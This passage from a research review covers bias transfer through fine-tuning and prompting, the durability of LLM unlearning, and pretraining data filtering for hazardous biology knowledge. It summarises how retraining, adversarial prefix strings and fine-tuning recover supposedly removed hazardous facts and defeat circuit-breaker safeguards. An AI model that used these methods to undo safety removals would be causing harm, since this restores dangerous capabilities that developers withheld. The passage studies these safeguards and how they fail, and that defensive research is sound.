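To protect the debiasing, one can freeze the debiased encoder and train only the new head, but this helped in just one of three tests. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, freezing lowered the template score from 12.23 to 7.82 but also made the classifier less accurate. From Gab to Stormfront, the score rose from 6.86 to 8.24. In the dialect test, the share of harmless tweets that the classifier accepted fell from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. A milder approach, penalising the encoder for moving away from its debiased weights, did not reliably help either. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less able to learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

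Their explanation for why debiasing survives ordinary fine-tuning concerns gradients, which measure how sensitive a quantity is to small changes in the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ, a word's importance changes by about

Δφ ≈ ∇φ · Δθ.

The team found that explanation regularization had reduced both φ and the size of its gradient ∇φ for group names. When this gradient is small, the first steps of fine-tuning barely change how much the classifier relies on these words. Both quantities stayed small for the rest of fine-tuning.

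The gradients may also help to predict when debiasing will last. At the end of upstream training, the gradients from the classification task and the fairness penalty cancel out. If both are small, the encoder has found a solution that suits both aims, and removing the penalty changes it little. If both are large, removing the penalty lets the classification gradient push the encoder back towards the bias. The researchers present this as a preliminary explanation. It fits the weaker results on unfamiliar data, since a solution that suits one task may not suit another, but they did not test that prediction.

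### How this fits with the 2022 experiments

Steed and colleagues used the same base model as this earlier work and chose their training settings to match it, so neither the model nor the settings explain why their debiasing had so little effect. A more likely reason is that the two teams changed different amounts of the model. SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the embeddings and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a real task, so every layer could learn to do the task while relying less on the bias.

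Steed and colleagues saw little conflict with the earlier study, because its upstream debiasing was a kind of fine-tuning and they had found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite biases from pretraining. On this reading, both studies show that training on a task changes a model more effectively than editing its embeddings does.

Another difference is that the earlier study's best figures come from artificial sentences, while the later study used real biographies and comments. On the one task they shared, their results are close. Jin and colleagues debiased an encoder on half of the biographies and fine-tuned it on the other half. The average gap between how well the classifier recognised men's and women's occupations was 13.83 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.59 after two stages without debiasing, and 11.99 after two stages with debiasing. Debiasing the encoder first narrowed the gap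 by only 0.6 of a point, about as much as the results vary from run to run. Debiasing during fine-tuning reduced the gap to 9.61.

Finally, the later data overlapped with the debiasing data to different degrees. The gains were largest when both sets came from the same site and smaller when the later data came from a different one. SentDebias involves no task, so the 2022 fine-tuning data had no debiasing task to overlap with.

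Retraining the model doesn't guarantee a large effect. Arzaghi and colleagues also used training to reduce gender bias, and most of the benefits to applications were small. Their method minimized the squared difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men", and used other terms to discourage the stereotypical answer, encourage the opposite one and keep the model's general behavior close to the original. They got better results by combining it with corrections during or after fine-tuning, and concluded that the developers of the base model and of the application should share the work of debiasing.

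### Biases that the fine-tuning data never touch

Fine-tuning can leave a bias in place simply because none of the new examples involve it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. It has a list of weights w, and predicts from w · x, where x is the list of numbers that describes an image. Each step of fine-tuning on an example x with the correct answer y changes the weights by

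Δw = −η (σ(w · x) − y) x,

where η is the size of the step and σ turns w · x into a probability. The change is always a multiple of x. If a pattern v is at right angles to every fine-tuning image, then v · Δw = 0 and the classifier's sensitivity to v stays exactly as it was. With 100 images described by 1,000 numbers each, at least 900 independent directions never change.

This argument is exact only for linear models, so the team tested it on neural networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and pretrained a network on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the network on other collections that contained no yellow squares, and counted how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the network misclassify it. When they retrained only the last layer, the planted bias appeared in every collection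 they tried. Retraining all the layers weakened it. In a further test, every other type of network tested was less affected than the one used in the main experiments.

The team then added yellow squares at random across all the classes in the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

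Biases can also persist when no layers are frozen. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 pictures in which four fifths of the old faces were men and four fifths of the young faces were women. They pretrained a control network on equal numbers of men and women in each age group. They then fine-tuned both networks on another 10,000 faces, balanced by age and gender. The first network remained more sensitive to gender than the control, even when they retrained every layer. This may be because both stages had the same task. The network could already judge age fairly well when fine-tuning began, so its remaining errors may have done little to reduce its reliance on gender.

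They also found biases in an unaltered ImageNet model, which associates chain-like patterns with fences and yellow circles with tennis balls. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images that includes neither class. When they placed a chain pattern over the test images, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, whether they had retrained one layer or all of them. The predictions of models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch barely changed. This comparison is looser than the one with faces because the control had no pretraining, and users are unlikely to place chain patterns over their images. Still, it qualifies the idea that a large fine-tuning set outweighs the base model, since 50,000 images did not correct an association that none of them involved.

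### Bias after prompting

A developer who adapts a language model by prompting has no fine-tuning data that could correct its biases. Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tested how far the biases persist under prompting. They used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." For each occupation, they calculated how often the model linked it to a male pronoun minus how often it linked it to a female one. They did this first by letting the model continue the text, an intrinsic test, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question. Some prompts also included worked examples.

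Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or above in all four models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the correlation stayed at 0.92 or above even with prompts to be fair or to be sexist.

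Even so, average bias fell, most clearly in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, where it went from 22 per cent in the intrinsic test to 10 per cent with a simple question. The same occupations still leaned the same way. But Sivakumar and colleagues found that telling the smaller Llama model that most people in certain jobs are of the less expected gender reduced its average bias from 28 to 9 per cent and reversed the correlation, to −0.47. No debiasing prompt worked consistently across models.

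The team also found correlations for other characteristics, from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socio-economic status. These are weaker evidence than the results for occupations. For example, the correlation for age (at least 0.98) is based on only two groups, old and not old, over five runs, and a correlation based on two groups can easily be close to 1.

For developers who only write prompts, this is good evidence that the choice of model matters. A question without worked examples adds no new training data, so a bias in the answers must come from the model or from the wording. But the results do not show what fine-tuning would do, because the researchers were in effect testing the same model twice. They also make no causal claim, and the correlations do not show that debiasing a model would make its prompted answers fairer. The team did cut Mistral 7B's average bias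 from 34 to 27 per cent by overriding its ten most biased attention heads (components that relate the words of a text to one another), but they measured this on the intrinsic test, not on prompted answers.

The four models in the study had already been through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. For two of them, the team also tested the base model from before that stage. Instruction tuning reduced the average bias from 41 to 34 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 31 to 29 per cent in Falcon 40B. The correlation between the scores before and after was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, so general-purpose fine-tuning evidently left the pattern of stereotypes almost intact in these models. A classifier fine-tuned on thousands of biographies is a different case, because its training data contain a great deal of new evidence about gender and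 jobs.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak and colleagues separated the two influences more directly, with an experiment they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used LoRA and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which made twelve models. Models should have similar biases if they share the source of those biases, whether that is the base model or the instruction data.

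The researchers tested for 32 cognitive biases by asking a model two versions of a question and comparing its answers. In the test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's usually do, and zero means no consistent shift.

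The pattern is clear in the average scores on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the instruction data made almost no difference, while changing the base model reversed the direction of the bias. The researchers chose this test because the two models were already known to differ on it, so it is not typical of the 32 tests.

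To compare all the biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. For each point, let a be its average distance from others in its own group and b its average distance from the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The base model therefore had more influence, but 0.104 is still low. On average, models with the same base were only about 11 per cent closer together than models with different bases.

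Much of the remaining variation was random. Three copies of T5, fine-tuned on the same Flan data, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring members of one's own group. Training only one copy would therefore not have given a reliable measure of that bias.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment does not show that pretraining data in particular caused the difference. LoRA may also have limited how far fine-tuning could change the models. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed both concerns by testing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared instruction datasets. These models also grouped by base model.

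The belief-bias results also show a problem with trying to remove biases before release. Both base models scored close to zero, and the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, in opposite directions in the two models. A developer who tested only the base models would have found almost nothing to correct.

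## The view that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it

A model can fail every question on a subject while the knowledge stays in its weights. Many researchers think unlearning usually just stops the model from using the knowledge, and that a little more training brings it back. The evidence for this view is strong for the most common unlearning methods, at least when they target facts from pretraining. One newer method has resisted relearning much better, though the tests it passed were less demanding than those the older methods failed.

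### How a small change can conceal an ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. This is hard to determine with a commercial model because outsiders don't know exactly what it learned in pretraining, so they trained small models on strings of letters that followed fixed rules and taught them tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

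In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting the letter a, and 0.1 per cent involved counting b. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that always had one more b than a. A model could solve these by learning to count b, or by counting a as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well on new strings only when they also had one more b than a, so it had evidently learned to count a and add one. Its accuracy at counting a fell sharply.

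The fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where C(x) is the original ability applied to a string x and g is a small extra step, in this case "add one". Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. The model no longer outputs the number of times "a" occurs, but it still computes that number as an intermediate step.

They looked for the concealed count with a probe, a simple linear model trained to read a quantity from another model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The probe could usually recover the count of a about as well as it could before fine-tuning. They also deleted the neurons (individual units of the network) that most interfered with counting a. After they deleted only 5 to 15, the model could count a again, but it became worse at counting b. The deletions are better evidence than the probe, because the probe might have computed part of the count itself,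 whereas deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a model to count.

Both results were clearest when the team fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe sometimes recovered less, so heavier fine-tuning can damage the ability itself.

Finally, they retrained the models to count a. When at least a tenth of the pretraining examples had been about b, the ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut version it took about 3,000 steps. A control model that had learned to count b but not a needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Existing knowledge therefore sped up relearning in every case, but much less where fine-tuning had relied on the shortcut.

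The team repeated the retraining test with models that wrote short, simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for the method that had suppressed twists most and for a control model pretrained on data without twists.

| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
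| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The suppressed models relearned faster, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps. Almost every percentage in the full results is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so the figures are rough. Models fine-tuned with the other methods still wrote twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories before any retraining, so those methods had hardly concealed the ability.

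### A toy model of relearning

A two-number model illustrates why hidden knowledge returns faster than a model can learn it from scratch. Let a be the strength of some knowledge, and let g be a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output, so that the output is g × a. Retraining aims for an output of 1, with a loss of ½(1 − ga)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then adds

0.1 × (1 − ga) × a to g, and 0.1 × (1 − ga) × g to a.

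If unlearning has shut the gate but left the knowledge intact, a starts at 1 and g at 0. The output then reaches 0.44 after five steps and passes 0.9 at step 15. If the model has learned neither part, both start at 0.01, and the output is only 0.03 after 30 steps and passes 0.9 at step 59. This is slower because a and g each change in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly when both are tiny.

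The ratio between 15 and 59 depends on the starting values, so it can't be applied to real models. With both numbers starting at 0.001, relearning would take about 83 steps. A more useful lesson is that when g is zero, the output doesn't depend on a, so training based only on the output gives no signal to change a, however long it continues.

The toy model doesn't show that unlearning shuts the gate. If both numbers start at 1 and training pushes the output towards zero, they shrink equally. Only experiments on real models can show whether unlearning shuts the gate or shrinks both numbers.

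### Gradient-based unlearning

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training texts. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse on the forget set. Used alone it usually wrecks the model, so most developers use gradient difference, which also trains the model normally on the retain set. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

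E_forget[log p(y | x)] − α E_retain[log p(y | x)],

where p(y | x) is the probability of the answer y to the question x, E is an average, and α sets how much the retain set matters. The first part has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Training can therefore keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answers.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with a copy from before unlearning. If r is the answer's present probability divided by its original one, the loss on the forget set is the average of

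(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

This levels off as r approaches zero. With β at 0.1, the value Choi and colleagues used, the push on an answer falls to two thirds of its initial strength once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before, and to below a fifth once it is ten billion times less likely. The model stays usable, but the push weakens as the answer becomes improbable, whether or not the underlying knowledge has changed.

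Both losses depend only on the probabilities of particular texts, and a model can lower those without losing the fact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports that gradient ascent, NPO and a related method suppressed only the phrasings in their training data. When its tests reworded the questions, 77 to 87 per cent of the models from these methods had kept the facts. Methods that edited the weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings, but also damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep. *SoK* (2025) notes that a model sometimes fails to produce an answer it was trained to forget but still gives it a high probability, so written answers can conceal even more of what the model has kept.

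### Scrambling the model's internal activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model instead of on its answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction u. Training then pushes the hidden states for forget-set texts towards a fixed point c·u, while keeping those for retain-set texts where they were. The loss is

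‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²,

where h is the hidden state now, h₀ is the hidden state before unlearning, and c sets how far along u the target lies. When the model reads a question about, say, a dangerous virus, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer.

Developers often change only some of the layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss applies at one target layer, and training updates a chosen set of layers that influence it. The layers after the target may therefore keep what they need to turn a normal hidden state into an answer. If fine-tuning stops the scrambling, the rest of the model can work as before. Later versions change the target point. One version, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), sets the target point's distance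 based on the size of the original hidden state, but it still misdirects the hidden states and does not specifically erase the facts.

Some researchers have looked for leftover knowledge with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while the second model answers a question. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that patching largely restored an unlearned model's answers and concluded that unlearning had changed how the model retrieves knowledge.

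*TULIP* (2026) gives a good reason to be careful with this inference. It separates recall into two stages, forming the fact from the question and reading the fact out as words. A model that had never learned a fact could do the second stage as well as one that had, given the right hidden state. Patching might therefore restore an unlearned model's answers even if the model had lost the fact completely, because the patch itself can supply the fact. A model trained only on the retain set is a useful control, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses one as its standard.

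### Recovering facts that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does not rely on patching. They first defined a fact as removed when it has zero mutual information with the unlearned weights, meaning that knowing the weights would not help anyone work out the fact. For example, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization began in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from chance variation in training.

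To estimate how much information remains, the researchers had a model unlearn a set of facts that give no clues about one another, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing the years of some events doesn't reveal the years of others, so the retraining can't teach the held-out answers. But if unlearning has given the model a general tendency to withhold the facts, retraining on some of them may remove that tendency for all of them. A large gain on the held-out fifth therefore suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

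The researchers mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and held back 157. Three of their four datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and questions about hazardous subjects, with overlapping items removed. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU, or training on wrong answers, and kept only versions that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set. They tried six learning rates for the retraining and reported the best result.

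Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 per cent for every method on facts from pretraining. This slightly overstates the share of knowledge that came back, because the questions had four options and a guesser would get a quarter of them right. For example, if the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean the unlearned model scored about 62. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing would leave 37 points for the unlearned model and 45 for the original, so the unlearned model would have about four fifths of the original's knowledge.

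Even when the researchers strengthened RMU on the history questions until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why unlearning failed to remove these facts.

The result was different for the fourth dataset, which consisted of invented people with random birth years. The researchers taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods left little or nothing to recover. Facts learned through brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested only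 one such dataset, but their result is a good reason to distrust durability tests that rely on invented facts.

The researchers also checked that their test could find known knowledge. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model reached 98 per cent accuracy, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 per cent, but retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The model had learned to hide some people's birthdays and not others', which made this a harder case than a blanket refusal.

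Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some might not reveal the others. The method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

### When a test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues accept that much unlearning may be shallow, but argue that many of the tests can't prove it. They mainly object that a test may itself put the knowledge back, as with the model that improved on questions about authors it had never encountered. They also examined a test that searches for a 100-token string which, placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information. With the string, the model scored 55 per cent on roughly 1,300 four-option questions. They estimate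 that this score required only about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained the answers.

They tested this by training a model on the test questions until it memorised them, then using that model to find a string. The string raised the accuracy of a different model, which had not memorised the questions, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. This shows that a string can raise a score even when there is no unlearned knowledge to revive. It doesn't show that the strings in earlier tests worked the same way, since those tests didn't start from a model that had memorised the answers.

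Results also depend on whether a multiple-choice question is scored by the letter the model prefers or by whether it can produce the text of the right answer. With the search string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent on letters but only 26.3 per cent on written answers. Fine-tuning likewise restored most of the models' ability to choose the right letter but much less of their ability to produce the text of the answer, especially in models unlearned with NPO. A model that can pick the right letter again may still be little help to someone who wants an explanation.

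Models also tended to relearn the knowledge from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who uses another format could therefore overestimate how durable the unlearning is. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will really use the model.

Deeb and Roger's design answers most of the first complaint. Their held-out facts were independent of the retraining facts, and a control that was never taught the birthdays gained only about six points over guessing. They couldn't build the same control for facts from pretraining, but a gain of that size would explain little of the recovery of those facts. The second complaint applies more directly to their study, because they measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions.

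Some other results are hard to explain as reteaching. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology questions RMU had cut from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Retraining on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4 per cent. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, though they may teach a model how to handle the format. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also recovered forgotten facts without adding new knowledge, for all the standard methods it tested. Recovery was often greater on questions that required combining several facts than on direct questions.

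### A method that gave back less

The strongest evidence against the hiding view comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set unchanged. It measures the distance between two sets of predictions, P and Q, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

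JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more common measure. The main difference is at the start of training. Suppose the model gives the next word of "No idea" a probability of 0.001. A KL loss then pushes on the prediction with a strength of about 2, and JSD with a strength of about 0.007. The gentler start does less damage to the rest of the model, so developers can continue unlearning for longer.

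Singh and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 obscure facts about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The model had learned these facts in pretraining. The researchers asked every question in many different wordings, sometimes after a few unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never got it right. The original model got 76 per cent of the facts right at least once.

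They then retrained the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on the retain set. The first tests relearning from harmless data, which Yoon and colleagues also studied. The table shows what percentage of the facts it was meant to forget each model knew after 400 steps of unlearning, and again after retraining.

| Method | After unlearning | After general-knowledge retraining | After retraining on the retain set |
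|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL version of the same approach | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The gains for gradient difference and the KL version show that retraining could revive hidden knowledge, which makes JensUn's 3 per cent more impressive. The length of unlearning mattered a great deal. After only 200 steps of JensUn, retraining on the retain set brought back 23 per cent.

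In a further experiment, closer to Deeb and Roger's design, the team retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five subjects and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If these subjects were typical, the original model would have known about 46 of the 60. The researchers also retrained a model on up to half of the Salem questions, and it never recovered more than one of the others. If the model had learned only a general habit of saying "No idea", retraining on some of the forgotten questions should have recovered far more of the rest.

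Even so, this was a weaker test than Deeb and Roger's. It used about 40 facts for retraining instead of 628, and the paper describes only one learning rate, whereas Deeb and Roger chose the best of six. The team also didn't give the original model the same retraining, so some of the missing answers could be due to general damage from 1,000 steps on a handful of questions.

The results for RMU suggest that the tests in the table were also easier to pass. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had supposedly removed, but in these tests RMU's score rose only from 11 to 23 per cent, far below the original 76. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since Singh and colleagues asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice letters. But if the tests missed much of RMU's hidden knowledge, they could have missed some of JensUn's too. The team ran the tougher experiment with held-out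 subjects only on JensUn, so its result can't be compared with other methods.

However, the result seems to hold for more than one model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a successor method, JensUn++, kept forgotten knowledge from returning in several models after retraining on the retain set. Singh and colleagues also found that JensUn's unlearning lasted when they stored the weights at lower precision, a step that had revived forgotten knowledge in earlier work on other methods.

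### Changing the weight updates instead of the loss

Choi and colleagues kept the usual unlearning losses but changed how training turns them into new weights. Standard training rules scale the change to each weight separately. The spectral update treats a table of weights as a whole. It breaks the gradient G (the table of changes that the loss calls for) into independent directions of different strengths,

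G = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ holds the strengths, and then changes the weights by −η U Vᵀ, which leaves the strengths out. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, a plain gradient step moves a hundred times further along the stronger one, while a spectral step moves equally along both. The full calculation is too slow for large models, so the researchers used three approximations.

Researchers tested relearning on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. After a model had unlearned a tenth of the data, they retrained it on a random tenth of the removed material and measured how easily it could complete a forgotten answer from its opening words. With gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the model recovered less after unlearning with spectral updates than with standard ones. The spectral version of NPO stayed close to a control model trained only on the retain set.

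That control is an advantage over the JensUn experiments. The overall scores need more caution because they combine memorisation, privacy and general usefulness. On one Llama model, the spectral version of RMU matched the retrained model's overall score of 0.74, but its privacy score was 0.85 against the retrained model's 1.00. The team also tried spectral updates on hazardous knowledge and on facts about famous people, both learned in pretraining, but reported no relearning results for either.

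Like every TOFU experiment, the relearning test used facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) has the same limitation. Models treated with its new method relearned TOFU answers more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, though the method still fell short of a retrained model. Deeb and Roger's birthday results are a reason not to assume that either method would do as well on facts from pretraining.

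## The view that lasting limits must be built in during pretraining

Most unlearning methods leave the targeted knowledge in the weights, so supporters of data filtering think developers should prevent the model from learning it. They still consider safety measures in the base model worthwhile, despite the failures of unlearning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.

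The argument applies only to hidden knowledge. A filtered model can still learn the subject from suitable texts, so the benefit of filtering depends on how much more training this takes than undoing unlearning does. In experiments, it has taken from one and a half times to more than ten times as much training, depending on how finely the developer filters and how the experimenter measures recovery.

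### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of texts and the others on the same collection without documents about biology that has legitimate uses but could also help someone develop a weapon.

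The team designed a two-stage filter to limit the computation needed. The first stage searched each document for specialised terms, using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this stage and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier used context to determine whether the remaining documents were really about the subject. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model did.

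For the first 500 billion tokens, both main versions of the filter used only the word list and removed 8.4 per cent of documents, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something. For the last 50 billion tokens, the "weak" version added the classifier, which let through about half of the flagged documents, while the "strong" version continued to use only the word list.

To test the models' knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about harmless biology related to weapons. The full set is a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and the team had trained its models only until they passed 50. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also wrote 1,076 questions for a second test, in which the model rates each answer without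 seeing the others. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent decline.

### What the filtered models withstood

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard resembles RMU. It changes the model's internal activations for dangerous texts so that they point in directions unrelated to the original ones. Before any further training, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

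The two approaches differed much more after fine-tuning. The researchers first tried targeted fine-tuning, training the models on the kind of content that the intervention had removed. They used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, with two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. The filtered models resisted throughout and withstood over ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards did.

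They then repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to test ordinary fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. We would expect this difference if the argument for filtering is right, because general training can't supply facts that are in neither the model nor the new data.

These results have limits. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the pretraining data, are not much in absolute terms. Their models were weaker than others of the same size and had no instruction tuning. The researchers claim lasting protection only for precise knowledge, and doubt that filtering works as well against tendencies such as toxicity. All their models process text, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language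 Models* (2026) has since studied filtering in models of protein sequences, where it is already the usual safeguard.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They tested the same models and concluded that a lack of information at release does not guarantee slow recovery. If they are right, developers can't infer that a limit will last just because the model lacks the information. They also need evidence about how quickly the model can learn.

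### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. This matters for any model with a search tool, although the researchers note that a person with the same tool could look up the information without the model.

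Circuit breaking helped here because it made the model worse at using dangerous passages it was given, even when they contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also protected better against prompts that contained worked examples. But no defence, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage. Filtering limits what a model knows, so a developer who also wants to limit what it can do with outside information needs other safeguards.

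### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard each one in full, even when only a phrase is medical. For example, an article about water-saving greenhouses may mention in passing that they reduce the risk of *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens to try to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

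They first labelled tokens as medical or not using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They identified 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it would cover the whole of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Because this procedure took too much computation to run on a whole pretraining collection, they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, which disagreed with the labels about 11 per cent of the time.

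The researchers filtered the medical tokens in two ways. Masking lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a placeholder so the model never sees them. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering worsened medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but worsened biology prediction less.

They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared them by effective compute, the amount of training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Let L(C) be the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with compute C. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f has a medical loss of ℓ, its effective compute is the value C* for which L(C*) = ℓ, and the slowdown is

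C_f / C*.

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. In this kind of experiment, larger models train on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the compute would have about 20 million parameters, a third as many as the smallest model in the main series. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the loss curve to models smaller than those Rathi and Radford compared.

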